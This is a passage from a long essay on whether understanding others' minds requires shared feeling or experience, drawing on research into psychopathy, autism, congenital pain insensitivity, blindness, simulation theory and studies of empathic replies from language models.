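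Chang and colleagues interpret this as a difference in mind-reading. They think the offenders could infer what the person in the film felt, but did so only when told to. But the instruction was to *feel with* the person, and the study measured the overlap with the participants' own experience, so the result seems to be about sharing feelings at least as much as inferring them.

This result is hard to reconcile with Decety's if psychopathy is a fixed inability to respond to others' pain. "Imagine that this is happening to someone else" is a weaker request than "feel with him", and perhaps only the stronger one works. Neither experiment can show from brain activity alone whether the offenders felt anything for the people in the films or cared what happened to them afterwards.

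### Dots on the wall

The contrast between being able to do something and doing it unasked also appeared in an experiment on what others see. It used a task that Dana Samson and colleagues designed in 2010. The participant looks at a picture of a room with red dots on its walls. A human figure, or avatar, stands in the middle and faces one wall. The participant might see three dots when only two are in front of the avatar and the third is behind it.

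Before each picture, participants see a word showing whose view to judge, and then a number. When the word is "YOU" and the number is 3, the right answer is yes if the participant sees three dots, whatever the avatar sees. Yet people answer more slowly and make more mistakes when the avatar sees a different number of dots than they do. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, because another's perspective interferes with judging one's own. When the word is "HE", people's own view interferes with their judgement of the avatar's, which is called egocentric interference.

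Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, gave the task to 106 prisoners. When reporting the avatar's view, men with high psychopathy scores did as well as the rest, and their own view interfered with their answers just as much. When reporting their own view, men with higher psychopathy scores had less interference from the avatar's view. Men with less of this interference also had more assault charges.

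Drayton and colleagues take this to show that people with psychopathy can work out what others see and think when it suits them, but don't do it automatically. This would explain how the same person can run a confidence trick, which takes close attention to what the victim believes, and then hurt someone apparently without considering them at all. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, reports that Drayton and colleagues also suggest that if such people consider another's point of view only when they need it, they may never think about the emotional consequences of what they do.

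If this is right, describing psychopathy as good mind-reading without shared feeling is too simple, because the mind-reading is also unusual in some way. But this conclusion depends on whether the interference comes from mind-reading.

Heyes thinks general processes of attention can imitate mind-reading. She and her colleagues tested a version with an arrow in place of the avatar, and the arrow interfered just as much. An arrow can't see, but it directs attention to one side of the room, and a person who looks there first will notice two dots before the third. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, used a different task that allowed finer measurements and again found equal interference in social and non-social conditions. Santos also worked on the prison experiment, and the two papers appeared within days of each other.

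Researchers have tried to settle this with goggles, as they did with apes. If the avatar wears goggles the participant knows are opaque, it still faces the dots but can't see them. Furlanetto and colleagues found in 2016 that the interference depended on whether the avatar could see, but Conway and colleagues found in 2017 that it didn't.

According to the attention explanation, people with psychopathy may just be good at ignoring whatever doesn't serve their present goal, whether a person or an arrow. Other evidence suggests they do attend to people differently. *Impaired attention toward the eyes in psychopathic offenders* reports that, when shown photographs of faces, psychopathic offenders looked less at the eyes than other offenders did, whatever emotion the face expressed.

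Rodriguez, Montandon and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive and Emotional Determinants of Automatic Perspective Taking in Healthy Adults*, studied 91 men without psychiatric disorders to find the source of the interference. The increase in mistakes caused by the avatar's view was related to the men's scores on a test of attention and impulsiveness, but not to their scores for empathy and mind-reading. If the interference is unrelated to empathy in these men, a lack of it seems unlikely to make prisoners callous.

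Rodriguez and colleagues also conclude that less attentive people show less interference, which would fit the attention explanation well. However, their average interference is negative, although the usual effect should be positive by their definition. If they subtracted the wrong way round, less attentive people showed more interference, and this result would count against that explanation.

A simple experiment would give prisoners both the avatar and the arrow versions. If interference from the arrow also falls as psychopathy rises, Drayton's result reflects a difference in attention. If only interference from the avatar falls, the difference is specific to how prisoners respond to people, though it may still not involve understanding minds.

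### Reasons to doubt the standard picture

The research on psychopathy is messier than most textbooks' description of it as intact cognitive empathy with impaired affective empathy. Chang and colleagues found that people with psychopathic traits consistently do well at inferring what others *think*, but that results for inferring what others *feel* are mixed. In one experiment, adults with psychopathy could judge that a cartoon character loved an object, but had difficulty judging that he loved the same object as another character. In another, callous teenagers were worse than others at judging the feelings of guests in a fifteen-minute film of a dinner party.

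Chang and colleagues propose that people with psychopathy manage simple judgements about feelings but struggle with complicated ones. They cite a brain-imaging study in which adults with psychopathy did a simple task as well as other people but showed more activity in regions involved in social thinking, perhaps because they were working harder for the same result. The explanation fits, but Chang and colleagues developed it after seeing which tasks people had failed, and almost any failed task can seem complicated in retrospect. They also mention another possible explanation, which is that the film shows a white, middle-class dinner party and some viewers may not have known many people like that.

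A 2023 meta-analysis by Song and colleagues fits the standard picture even less well. Across the studies it combined, people with more psychopathic traits did somewhat worse on theory-of-mind tasks, with no clear difference between tasks about thoughts and tasks about feelings. This casts doubt on the idea that psychopaths are unusually good at reading minds, but the association was small enough that many people with high psychopathy scores must still read others well.

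The brain findings also have problems. In a 2022 systematic review of more than a hundred imaging studies of psychopathy, Philip Deming and colleagues found that most results for the amygdala were null, though textbooks give this region a central role. In 2021, Jarkko Jalava and colleagues compared original studies of brain structure in psychopathy with the reviews that summarised them, and found that the reviews mentioned null results much less often. People who read only the reviews would therefore think the brain differences were better established than they are.

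Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths have also criticized the diagnosis. In 2020 they reviewed research on people with high PCL-R scores and concluded that it doesn't support the common belief that such people are uniquely dangerous, impossible to treat and without a conscience. Jalava and Griffiths had earlier complained that philosophers writing about psychopathy tend to pick the studies that suit their argument and treat them as settled.

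Even if most of this is right, the research can still teach us something. A few people who clearly read others well and clearly don't share their feelings would be enough to show that one ability can exist without the other, even if psychopathy isn't a single disorder with one cause in the brain. Group averages and correlations of −0.26 don't identify such people, because the same results could occur if everyone in the group were a little low on both. Researchers would need to find individuals who score normally on demanding tests of mind-reading and very poorly on tests of shared feeling, and then show that they do so again a year later.

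### Are autism and psychopathy mirror images?

Robbins and Jack used autism and psychopathy to support their distinction between the intentional stance and the phenomenal stance. Taking the phenomenal stance means regarding something as a subject of experience whose feelings matter. They proposed that autistic people have difficulty with the intentional stance but take the phenomenal stance normally, while people with psychopathy have difficulty only with the phenomenal stance. This double dissociation would suggest that people have two separate ways of thinking about others.

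The results from Jones and Lockwood suggest this, as does a questionnaire study by Rogers and colleagues that Jones and colleagues describe. In that study, autistic people scored lower than others on perspective-taking but not on affective empathy. Rogers and colleagues suggested that autistic people may seem cold in everyday life because they struggle to work out someone else's point of view. Jones and colleagues add that autistic people appear to show as much concern as others when someone makes that point of view clear to them.

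"Mirror images" is still a poor description, because if autism and psychopathy were opposite ends of one scale, nobody could have both. Researchers have found autistic children with psychopathic tendencies, who do badly on both kinds of task. In Lockwood's sample, autistic and psychopathic traits had a weak positive correlation (0.24). The two conditions look like partly independent difficulties that a person can have in any combination, and Robbins and Jack's argument requires only that.

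The autism half of their claim faces a more serious objection. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people find it hard to understand each other, but that psychologists had looked only at the autistic side. He called this mutual difficulty the double empathy problem. When an autistic person and a colleague misread each other, only the autistic person's mistake is treated as a symptom.

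In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues tested the idea by asking autistic and non-autistic people to move two triangles around to express mental states such as mocking or coaxing. They then showed the animations to other people. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising what autistic people had meant than what non-autistic people had meant, which the usual test would count as some trouble reading minds. A simple version of Milton's idea would also predict that autistic viewers do better with animations by autistic people, but they did not show this matching advantage.

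Experiments on conversation have given mixed results. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more, as Milton would have expected. The researchers repeated the experiment with 311 people and reported in 2025 that all three kinds of chain did about equally well. The larger experiment doesn't support the idea of a special barrier between the groups, but it also doesn't suggest that autistic people communicate badly.

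Laboratory tests of mind-reading don't separate the groups cleanly. The autistic boys in Jones's study scored 13.2 out of 14 on the chocolate story. In *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences*, a study of about 290 teenagers, those with more autistic-like experiences showed as much interference on the dot task as the others. Autistic people vary widely, and some pass every test psychologists have devised.

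Milton's argument also changes what a low score on a test of mind-reading means, because non-autistic people usually wrote the answer key. This matters little when the question is where a girl thinks the chocolate is, but more when it is what a guest at a dinner party felt or what a triangle was trying to do. So the evidence that autistic people generally share others' feelings, or at least care about them, is reasonably good, and the claim that they can't take the intentional stance is much too strong. One side of Robbins and Jack's double dissociation is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2006.

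### Does the psychopath lack knowledge or only a motive?

Philosophers became interested in psychopathy because psychopaths seem to be real examples of the amoralist, a person they had long imagined who knows that an act is wrong and doesn't care. If such people exist, moral knowledge doesn't by itself motivate anyone. Others deny that psychopaths really have this knowledge. They think a psychopath learns the word "wrong" the way a colour-blind person learns "red". He can usually use it correctly by relying on what others say, but he doesn't fully understand it. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, also compared it to colour-blindness.

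A 1995 experiment by Blair seemed to support the second view. Most people, including small children, distinguish between harming someone and merely breaking a rule. They think talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair found that offenders with psychopathy did not make this distinction. Surprisingly, they treated both as wrong even if an authority allowed them. Blair suspected that they wanted to show the experimenters how well they had learned the rules.

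In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive. They told prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones, so a prisoner could no longer look good by calling everything wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores had no clear relation to how well they did. This makes it hard to argue that people with psychopathy can't tell which acts are harmful. Maaike Cima and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from moral dilemmas in a 2010 paper titled *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*.

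A defender of the knowledge view can say that we would expect the colour-blind person to sort a list correctly too, because he knows that tomatoes and fire engines belong together. To make progress, we need to say what else there is to know about harm.

People with psychopathy feel pain, and the men Decety scanned responded strongly when they imagined their own, so they don't seem to lack knowledge of what pain is like. Fear may be different, because the boys in Jones's study expected to feel less of it than others did. Someone who has hardly ever been afraid may not fully understand what he does to a person he threatens. This could explain some indifference to others' fear, but it probably doesn't explain indifference to their pain from an injury such as a broken finger.

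It would be strange to say that psychopaths don't know other people's pain is as real as their own. A torturer who doubted that his victim felt anything would have no reason to go on, and a man who threatens someone to get money is relying on the victim's fear.

The psychopath doesn't seem to treat another's pain as a *reason* to stop causing it. Whether we call this missing knowledge or a missing motive depends on the ethical question of whether there are facts about what we have reason to do. Someone who believes in such facts can say that the psychopath fails to recognize one of them, while someone who doesn't will say that he knows all the facts but has no desire to stop.

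The two descriptions suggest different treatments. If people with psychopathy lack knowledge, showing them what they have been missing should help. Meffert's result is slightly encouraging, since instructing offenders to feel with others made their brains respond more like other people's. But if they lack a motive, teaching them about others' feelings may do harm. Jones and colleagues warn that training children with psychopathic traits to recognise emotions could make them better at manipulating their victims. So far the evidence fits a missing motive somewhat better, because nobody has identified a fact about harm that people with psychopathy reliably get wrong. The problem may also be one of habit. They may have both the knowledge and some capacity to care but rarely use either, if Drayton is right that they seldom consider another's perspective unless it is useful to them.

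The rats make the motive view more plausible. If a rat frees its cagemate because the cagemate's distress upsets it, the rat has the motive without any idea of what harm is or why it matters. Humans presumably have something like this motive, and it is more basic than their knowledge of one another's beliefs.

People with psychopathy may know what another person feels without sharing the feeling or caring about it. But they are conscious, so their case can't show whether someone could know this without ever having felt anything. A man with a high PCL-R score who sees that his victim is in pain may well be drawing on memories of his own pain.

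## Whether understanding a feeling requires having felt it

A person who has never been in pain has no memories of pain to draw on. If he can still tell what a broken finger is like for someone else, he must work it out some other way. Whether that is possible depends partly on how people understand other minds, and philosophers have two main accounts of that.

### Generalisations or a borrowed mind

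Suppose the guard hears a crash at the back of the warehouse, and the thief wants to predict what the guard will do. According to theory-theory, the thief has a stock of generalisations about minds, much as a mechanic has generalisations about engines. One might be that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. The thief knows that this guard wants to keep his job and believes he has to look into noises to keep it, so he infers that the guard will go to the back.

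The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives another example of such a law: someone with working eyes who looks towards an object in good conditions will, other things being equal, see it. Most people couldn't state these laws, just as they couldn't state most of the grammar of their own language. Some theory-theorists think children learn them as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses. Others think the core laws are innate.

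In the simulation account, the thief uses his own mind to predict what the guard will do. He pretends to want to keep the job and to believe that he has to look into noises. He feeds these pretend states to the process he normally uses to make decisions, and it produces a pretend decision to go to the back. He doesn't act on this decision, but attributes it to the guard. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or she can build a model and see what it does.

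Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern version of simulation in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later developed the most detailed one. In Goldman's version, the thief first produces the pretend state, then classifies it by introspection, and finally judges that the guard is in a state of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman thinks of introspection as a process that takes in a state's neural properties and outputs a label, so even this stage doesn't obviously require the thief to feel anything.

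Gordon's account leaves out introspection. To find out whether the guard thinks someone has broken in, the thief imagines being the guard and asks himself whether someone has broken in. He thinks about doors and noises as they appear from where the guard stands, and reports his answer as the guard's belief.

Simulation theory predicts that people who use their own minds as a model for someone else's will sometimes forget to leave out things the other person lacks. People do make such mistakes. For example, when they judge what an avatar sees, their own view of the dots on a wall interferes. A theory-theorist can explain these mistakes too, for instance by saying that people are careless about what they feed into the theory. According to Alonso (2019), in *Understanding Other Conscious Minds*, the dominant view is now a hybrid, in which people theorise about some things and simulate others.

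Alonso describes an experiment by Brandon Bio, Taylor Webb and Michael Graziano that supports the simulation half. People process what appears on one side of their visual field better than what appears on the other. The experimenters showed people a figure seen from above and asked whether the figure could see an object. How fast people answered depended on which side of the *figure's* visual field the object was on, as if they were using their own visual system, with its bias, to work out what the figure saw. This is evidence that they reused their visual system, but it doesn't show whether the reuse felt like anything.

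### The wet footprint

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, was dissatisfied with the usual description of simulation. She imagined a man who could feed his heart pretend inputs, such as those from climbing three flights of stairs, and read off how fast it beat. He could then predict how fast other people's hearts would beat after the same climb. But he would be using his heart as a store of information about hearts, which is more or less what a theory is. She argued that if simulation only means running one's own machinery in this way, it isn't clearly different from having a theory that one can't put into words.

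Her own argument concerns the content of thoughts. Suppose the guard finds a wet footprint on a dry night. The thief can guess that the guard will think of the canal behind the warehouse, and then of the window on that side. No law of psychology connects wet footprints with canals, so the thief has to make this guess by thinking about water, the weather and the building, as the guard will.

A theory-theorist would find it difficult to add enough generalisations to cover the case, because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to almost any other. Knowing that a cleaner mopped the floor an hour ago would change the guard's conclusion, and so would knowing that the cleaner is on holiday. People who tried to program computers to reason about everyday situations met a similar difficulty, the frame problem. They could not find a general way to specify which facts stored in a system are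 relevant in a given situation.

Heal points out that a theory-theorist must suppose that this problem has a solution that can be stated in finite terms, and that every child already knows it without being able to state it. It is simpler to suppose that children learn to think about footprints and canals, then use the same ability to think about someone else's thoughts. She compares this to wondering what would happen if it rained, which uses the same ability as believing that it is raining, with something added. She grants that people also know some general truths, such as that beliefs and desires lead to actions, but denies that anyone can work out from these truths what a *particular* set of beliefs will lead to.

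Heal says she isn't trying to prove that no adequate theory exists. Her argument is also less convincing when people reason badly. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own one-dollar lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Stich and Nichols argued that most of us don't predict this, although we should if we predict others by running our own decision-making. Anton Kühberger and colleagues later had trouble reproducing Langer's result, so it may not be the best example. But Heal's argument doesn't depend on it, because she is concerned with thoughts that lead to one another because of their content, and picking a ticket is no reason to value it more.

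If Heal is right, predicting another thinker requires being able to think about the same things in a similar way, but it doesn't follow that the predictor has to feel anything. The thief's thoughts about the canal would be just as useful to him if he had them without any experience. In *Rethinking Co cognition*, Stich and Nichols later discussed Heal's distinction between "off-line simulation", a hypothesis about hidden mental machinery, and "co-cognition", which means thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. Neither definition includes feeling. In *Simulation, Theory and Content*, Heal (2003) suggested that simulation is central to understanding the contents of other people's mental states but much less clearly relevant to other aspects of those states. The painfulness of a pain is a good candidate for one of these other aspects, since it isn't a conclusion that anyone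 draws from premises.

A language model might therefore be a simulator in Heal's sense. Such models handle relevance fairly well in ordinary stories, even though nobody wrote a theory of relevance for them. Researchers could test the idea by disrupting what a model has learned about canals and checking whether its predictions about the guard's thoughts get worse in the same way. If they do, the model presumably predicts what the guard will think by working out for itself what follows from the footprint, much as the chess program Leela predicts an opponent's replies by running its own search from the opponent's side.

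### Bats, tomatoes and the limits of description

Philosophers who think that understanding requires experience usually start from how states feel. Their argument has three steps.

1. Some attributions concern what a state is *like* for the person in it, such as what the guard's fear feels like to him.
2. One can know what a state is like only by having had such a state.
3. So a being that has never had any experience cannot make these attributions.

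Thomas Nagel's 1974 article *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* is the best-known source for the second step. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. Nagel could imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down all day and catching insects in his mouth, but this would tell him only what it would be like for *him* to live that way. He wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought his own experience didn't give him what he needed to imagine that.

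In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learns about the world from a black-and-white screen. She knows all the physical and physiological facts about seeing colours. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she apparently learns for the first time what it is like to see red. In a 1986 article, Jackson stressed that part of what she learns is about other people. She realises how poor her idea of their mental lives was while she was studying them.

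Both philosophers were arguing about whether physical science leaves something out, and Jackson later changed his mind. The argument about mind-reading doesn't depend on the answer. David Lewis thought that Mary learns no new fact when she leaves the room and only gains some abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by looking. Someone who accepts this can still say that Mary lacked something in the room that she needed to understand other people fully.

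Mary's missing knowledge would hardly show, though. Inside the room, she can tell from a brain scan that someone is seeing red. She knows what caused it and that red looks more like orange than like green, and she can predict that the person will stop at a red light. She can even say that the person's state feels like something. Similarly, Nagel thought that he and a person deaf and blind from birth could not know what each other's experience was like, but that each could still believe the other's experience had a character of its own. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that a being without experience could attribute feelings to others. If the argument works, such a being would do so without knowing what those feelings are like.

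The second step is also too strong if "such a state" means exactly the same state. David Hume, who thought that ideas come from experience, allowed that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade. Someone who has never broken a finger may know quite well what breaking one is like because he has shut his hand in a door. So the step should require only experience of something similar enough, and we can't determine how similar that is by reasoning alone.

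### What the zombie has instead

Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet replied to a related argument in 2007 by considering a zombie. When a zombie touches a hot pan, it feels nothing, but it enters a state with the same causes and effects as pain. They called such states "schmenomenal". The zombie can recognise and remember this state, and it has a concept of the state that it can't reduce to a physical description. These states and concepts play the same role for the zombie as feelings and our concepts of them do for us. A zombie Mary would leave the black-and-white room, look at the tomato and say that she had finally found out what red was like.

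A defender of the argument from experience will answer that zombie Mary is wrong, because there is nothing it is like for her to see red. This seems correct, but the disagreement then seems to matter little to mind-reading. By definition, zombie Mary lacks the feeling itself, but her predictions improve exactly as much as Mary's do. If she comforts a child who has burned his hand, she will say the same things at the same moments as Mary would.

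Rusu (2024), in *Is Phenomenal Consciousness Necessary for Mindreading?*, works out what each account of mind-reading implies for zombies and for language models, which he takes to feel nothing. He distinguishes a weak version of simulation, which only copies what a state does, from a strong version, in which the simulator recreates the feeling and then grasps what it is like before attributing it to the other person.

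| Account | Zombie | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-theory | Can read minds | Can read minds |
| Weak simulation | Can read minds | May be able to |
| Strong simulation | Can't read minds | Can't read minds |

The table is useful, but its entries for strong simulation are more about the meaning of "understanding" than about anything zombies can't do. By definition, a zombie predicts behaviour as well as a human does, so Rusu's statement at one point that, on the strong version, predicting others' behaviour requires experience cannot be right. His claim that zombies and language models would imitate mind-reading without genuine understanding is more defensible, because it is about what counts as understanding.

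Rusu also extends the idea of schmenomenal states to language models, but this doesn't follow. We know that a zombie has a counterpart of fear, with a racing heart and an urge to run, because we stipulated that it functions as we do. We can't assume the same of a language model, which may have internal states that represent a character's fear and affect what it writes about her, without having any state that does for the model what fear does for a person. It would then be more like Mary in her room than like her zombie twin.

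Alonso thinks people can attribute experiences by theorising, but that simulation represents those experiences better. When you look at the *Mona Lisa*, you see a face of a very specific shape, from one angle, with more detail than you could put into a single thought. A description leaves out most of this detail, while a mental image can copy much of it. He attributes the gap to a limitation of human psychology, and accepts that a being with a more advanced theory could represent the whole experience without simulating it. On his account, the second step of the argument is a claim about humans, which researchers can test by studying people who have never had a certain experience.

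### People who have never felt pain

A rare inherited condition leaves some people unable to feel bodily pain from birth. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how these people judge other people's pain. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post on the study, none of the twelve patients winced, pulled away or reported discomfort when the researchers pricked or pinched them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius to their limbs and faces.

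The patients and a larger comparison group rated from 1 to 10 how much imaginary situations, including a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, would hurt other people. The two groups' ratings did not differ. The patients were also about as likely as others to see pain in photographs or films of faces. But when they watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar or a boxer badly twisting an ankle, without seeing the victim's face or hearing a cry, they gave lower ratings than the comparison group. Their ratings also varied more, and they found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

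This pattern makes sense if experience is a source of information. People talk about dentists and mosquitoes, so a patient can learn from them which is worse. Anyone who has learned to read faces can see pain in them. But people rarely say how much it hurts to fall off a skateboard onto your back at a certain speed, so someone who has had a few bad falls can make a better guess. The patients still thought that the accidents hurt, but they underestimated how much.

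Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also judged others to be in more pain, but the comparison group showed no such connection. Danziger and colleagues think a strong tendency to empathise can make up for the missing experience. That is possible, but a correlation among twelve people can easily mislead, and people might also describe themselves as empathic because they pay attention to others' injuries.

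Danziger then led a brain-imaging study of patients with the same condition. *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), a summary published by the French national research centre (CNRS), reports that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which usually respond both to one's own pain and to other people's, responded normally when the patients observed pain. Decety found these same regions responding less in prisoners with psychopathy, and the same caution applies here. The regions react to anything important, so the patients' responses may not mean that they shared the pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises this possibility, and also suggests that the patients may have responded normally because they deliberately took the other person's perspective.

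The British Psychological Society's report on the study gives some support to the second suggestion. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that people use to take another's perspective, but only in the patients. The researchers thought the patients were using their understanding of others' emotions to compensate for the bodily sensations they couldn't simulate.

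In people who can feel pain, their own experience of it does seem to contribute to how they understand pain in others. When the hypnosis experiment reduced volunteers' own pain, their brains also responded less to the pain of others. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues got a similar result with a placebo that participants believed was a painkiller. In 2000 Andrew Calder and colleagues described a patient, known as N.K., who had trouble recognising disgust in faces and voices after damage to the insula and a nearby region. He was also less disgusted than other people by things such as spoiled food. Goldman and others treat cases like this as evidence that we recognise some emotions by reproducing them in ourselves.

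N.K. had presumably felt disgust for years before his injury, so he still knew what it was like, but he had lost some machinery that he used both to feel disgust and to recognise it. The pain patients had never felt pain, yet they recognised it well in faces. Together, the cases suggest that recognising a feeling depends more on which machinery a person uses than on whether the person has ever had the feeling.

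These patients all had other unpleasant feelings, and had presumably been frightened, lonely and disappointed. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* reports a suggestion that they may relate the pain they see to emotional pain of their own. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher, says in the article that most of us do something similar when we feel for a dog that has hurt its tail. So the patients are evidence against the strict version of the second step, which requires having had the same feeling, but not against the weaker version, which requires only having had *some* bad feeling.

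### Peeking and staring

John Locke wrote in 1690 about a blind man who had thought hard about colours and one day said he knew what scarlet was and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke meant this as a joke about the limits of words. But the comparison was reasonable, since scarlet and the sound of a trumpet are both intense and attract attention, and the man had evidently learned this from other people.

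Marina Bedny and colleagues have studied how much people blind from birth know about seeing. In a 2009 experiment, blind and sighted adults listened to stories in which characters formed beliefs from what they saw or heard. A group of brain regions that usually respond when people think about others' beliefs responded in much the same way in both groups, including during the stories about seeing. In a 2014 follow-up led by Jorie Koster-Hale, activity in one of these regions differed depending on whether the character had seen or heard the evidence, in both blind and sighted people.

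These experiments mainly concern the link between seeing and knowing, which the apes also had to understand in the competition for food. Bedny and colleagues went further in 2019, when they asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The 2,041 pairs included verbs about seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and verbs about light, such as "sparkle" and "flash". The researchers could not distinguish the two groups' judgements of these visual verbs. Both groups treated staring as long and intense and peeking as brief, and both distinguished lights by brightness and regularity. The groups differed only in that blind people agreed with one another more than sighted people did about verbs of touch and sound.

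Blind people probably learn much of what they know about colour from conversation. If so, much of what might seem to require sight can be learned from how people talk, and a language model could learn it too. Mary would then learn less on leaving the room than it seemed. She would already know how colours relate to each other, what they remind people of and which ones people find soothing.

But nobody in the experiment had to know what red looks like. Two people could agree about every pair of verbs even if one had never seen light. Blind participants also have hearing and touch, and briefly touching an object is in some ways like peeking at it. We can't find a human who has never felt anything and compare her questionnaire answers with everyone else's. The studies show that people can use one kind of experience to understand a surprising amount about another, but they can't show how much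 someone with no experience at all could understand.

### Compassion from a program

Language models may be in that position, and many people now tell them about bereavements and frightening diagnoses, often getting kind replies. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that AI can't replace human empathy in healthcare, however good the technology gets. In their view, a doctor's own emotional response helps her see what matters to a patient. They think a program without emotions can only imitate that response, and that it would be wrong to substitute the imitation for it.

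Anat Perry offered a different reason in 2023, arguing that people value empathy partly because it requires giving something up. A friend who listens for an hour has chosen to give you time she could have given someone else, while a program that replies to everybody at once gives up nothing. This argument would apply about as well to a machine that knew exactly how you felt. It might even apply to a machine with feelings, if it could feel for everyone at once.

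Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom defended AI programs that express empathy in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). People have less empathy to give at the end of a long shift, and they give more of it to those who resemble them. A program doesn't get tired, and it can help someone at three in the morning who has nobody else to talk to. If that person feels better afterwards, Inzlicht and colleagues consider that a benefit regardless of what the program feels.

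In 2025 Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht published four experiments in which 556 people read descriptions of personal experiences, followed by replies from a language model or a person. On average, readers rated the model's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and when readers knew who had written each reply. However, the readers were judging single written replies to somebody else's troubles, and a crisis responder's skill may show mostly in her follow-up questions.

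Matan Rubin and colleagues, including Perry, asked people about their own emotional experiences in nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote all the replies to their accounts, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants found the replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated these replies lower when they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI. The human label had a much larger effect on replies that expressed shared feeling and care than on those that only expressed understanding.

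The two sets of results are compatible because Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, while Rubin and colleagues compared different labels on the same kind of text. People may think that a model writes better consolation than a stranger and still wish a human had written it. Joshua Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht found something like this when they let people choose. Most chose to hear from a human, but those who heard from the AI rated the response more highly.

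Ratings of compassion measure how a reply comes across. To test whether a model correctly identifies what someone feels, researchers have to compare its answer with the person's own account. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak did this in 2024 and found that an AI system estimated writers' emotions more accurately than human responders did. This is the kind of knowledge Mary has in her room. It covers which emotion a person has and how strong it is, which is what a doctor or a friend needs to know for many purposes.

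Sharing a feeling is different from understanding it, and a person who shares it may lack knowledge that the detached observer has. In his foreword to Mezzenzana and Peluso's *Conversations on Empathy* (2023), Murray Smith imagines watching a friend take a phone call. Her shoulders slump and he feels her distress, but he can't tell without asking whether someone has died or she has lost her job. Smith also quotes a patient who was glad that her doctor stayed calm, because she didn't want to see her own fear in his face. This is a problem for Montemayor and colleagues, unless they can argue that the doctor was moved and hid it well.

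Rating experiments can't show whether a model shares anyone's feelings, since a person with psychopathy could presumably learn to write replies that score well. But participants in Rubin's studies seem to have distinguished between understanding a feeling and sharing it. A program that writes "that sounds frightening" may be right even if it feels nothing, whereas "I'm frightened for you" is true only if the program can be frightened. Labeling replies as human affected ratings most for replies of the second kind.

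## Whether mind-reading has to be conscious

The thief can work out that the guard still thinks the torch is on the crate without either of them feeling anything about the torch. But the thief may still have to be conscious while he does it, if the processes that attribute beliefs to others run only in a conscious mind.

He might do it unconsciously in two ways. He might fail to see the guard's head turn, as a person with blindsight fails to see a line, but still use the information. Or he might see the head turn and start treating the guard as someone who knows about the torch, without noticing that he has concluded anything. Evidence about one way is often not evidence about the other.

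### The inner eye

The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thought consciousness evolved because it helped animals understand one another. In *The Inner Eye* (1986), he argued that our ancestors' hardest problems came from living together. An animal that could observe some of its own brain's workings would have a ready-made model of its companions. If it knew from its own experience that hunger led to bad temper, it could expect trouble from a companion that hadn't eaten. On this account, mind-reading depends on consciousness. Gallup's hypothesis about mirrors is similar.

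Humphrey had earlier spent years working with Helen, a monkey without a visual cortex, who learned to walk around obstacles and pick up currants. If he is right, an animal with only Helen's kind of sight might find currants easily but struggle to understand that another monkey had seen them.

However, Humphrey's inner eye is useful because of the information it provides. An animal whose brain monitored its own hunger, and used the result to predict others, would have the same advantage whether or not the monitoring felt like anything. Humphrey's argument therefore supports a link between mind-reading and self-monitoring, but it needs a further step to link mind-reading to felt experience. The scrub jays that protected their food only after they had stolen food themselves fit a link with self-monitoring. An animal that read minds well but couldn't monitor its own states at all would count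 against that link.

### Mind-reading turned inwards

Peter Carruthers has argued that phenomenal consciousness depends on mind-reading. *Consciousness and Theory of Mind* (Sebastián, 2016) describes the theory he published in 2000. Carruthers thinks that what a state represents depends partly on what the systems that use it can do with it. Suppose an animal has a perception that represents something as red. If the animal can read minds, it also distinguishes how things are from how they seem. Because its mind-reading system can use the perception, the perception comes to represent *seeming red* as well as red. According to Carruthers, this double content makes the perception phenomenally conscious.

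If so, a rat that can't read minds feels nothing, however distressed it looks. Many people would reject the theory for that reason alone. Sebastián doesn't, because he thinks our intuitions about animals could be wrong, but he would prefer a theory without this consequence.

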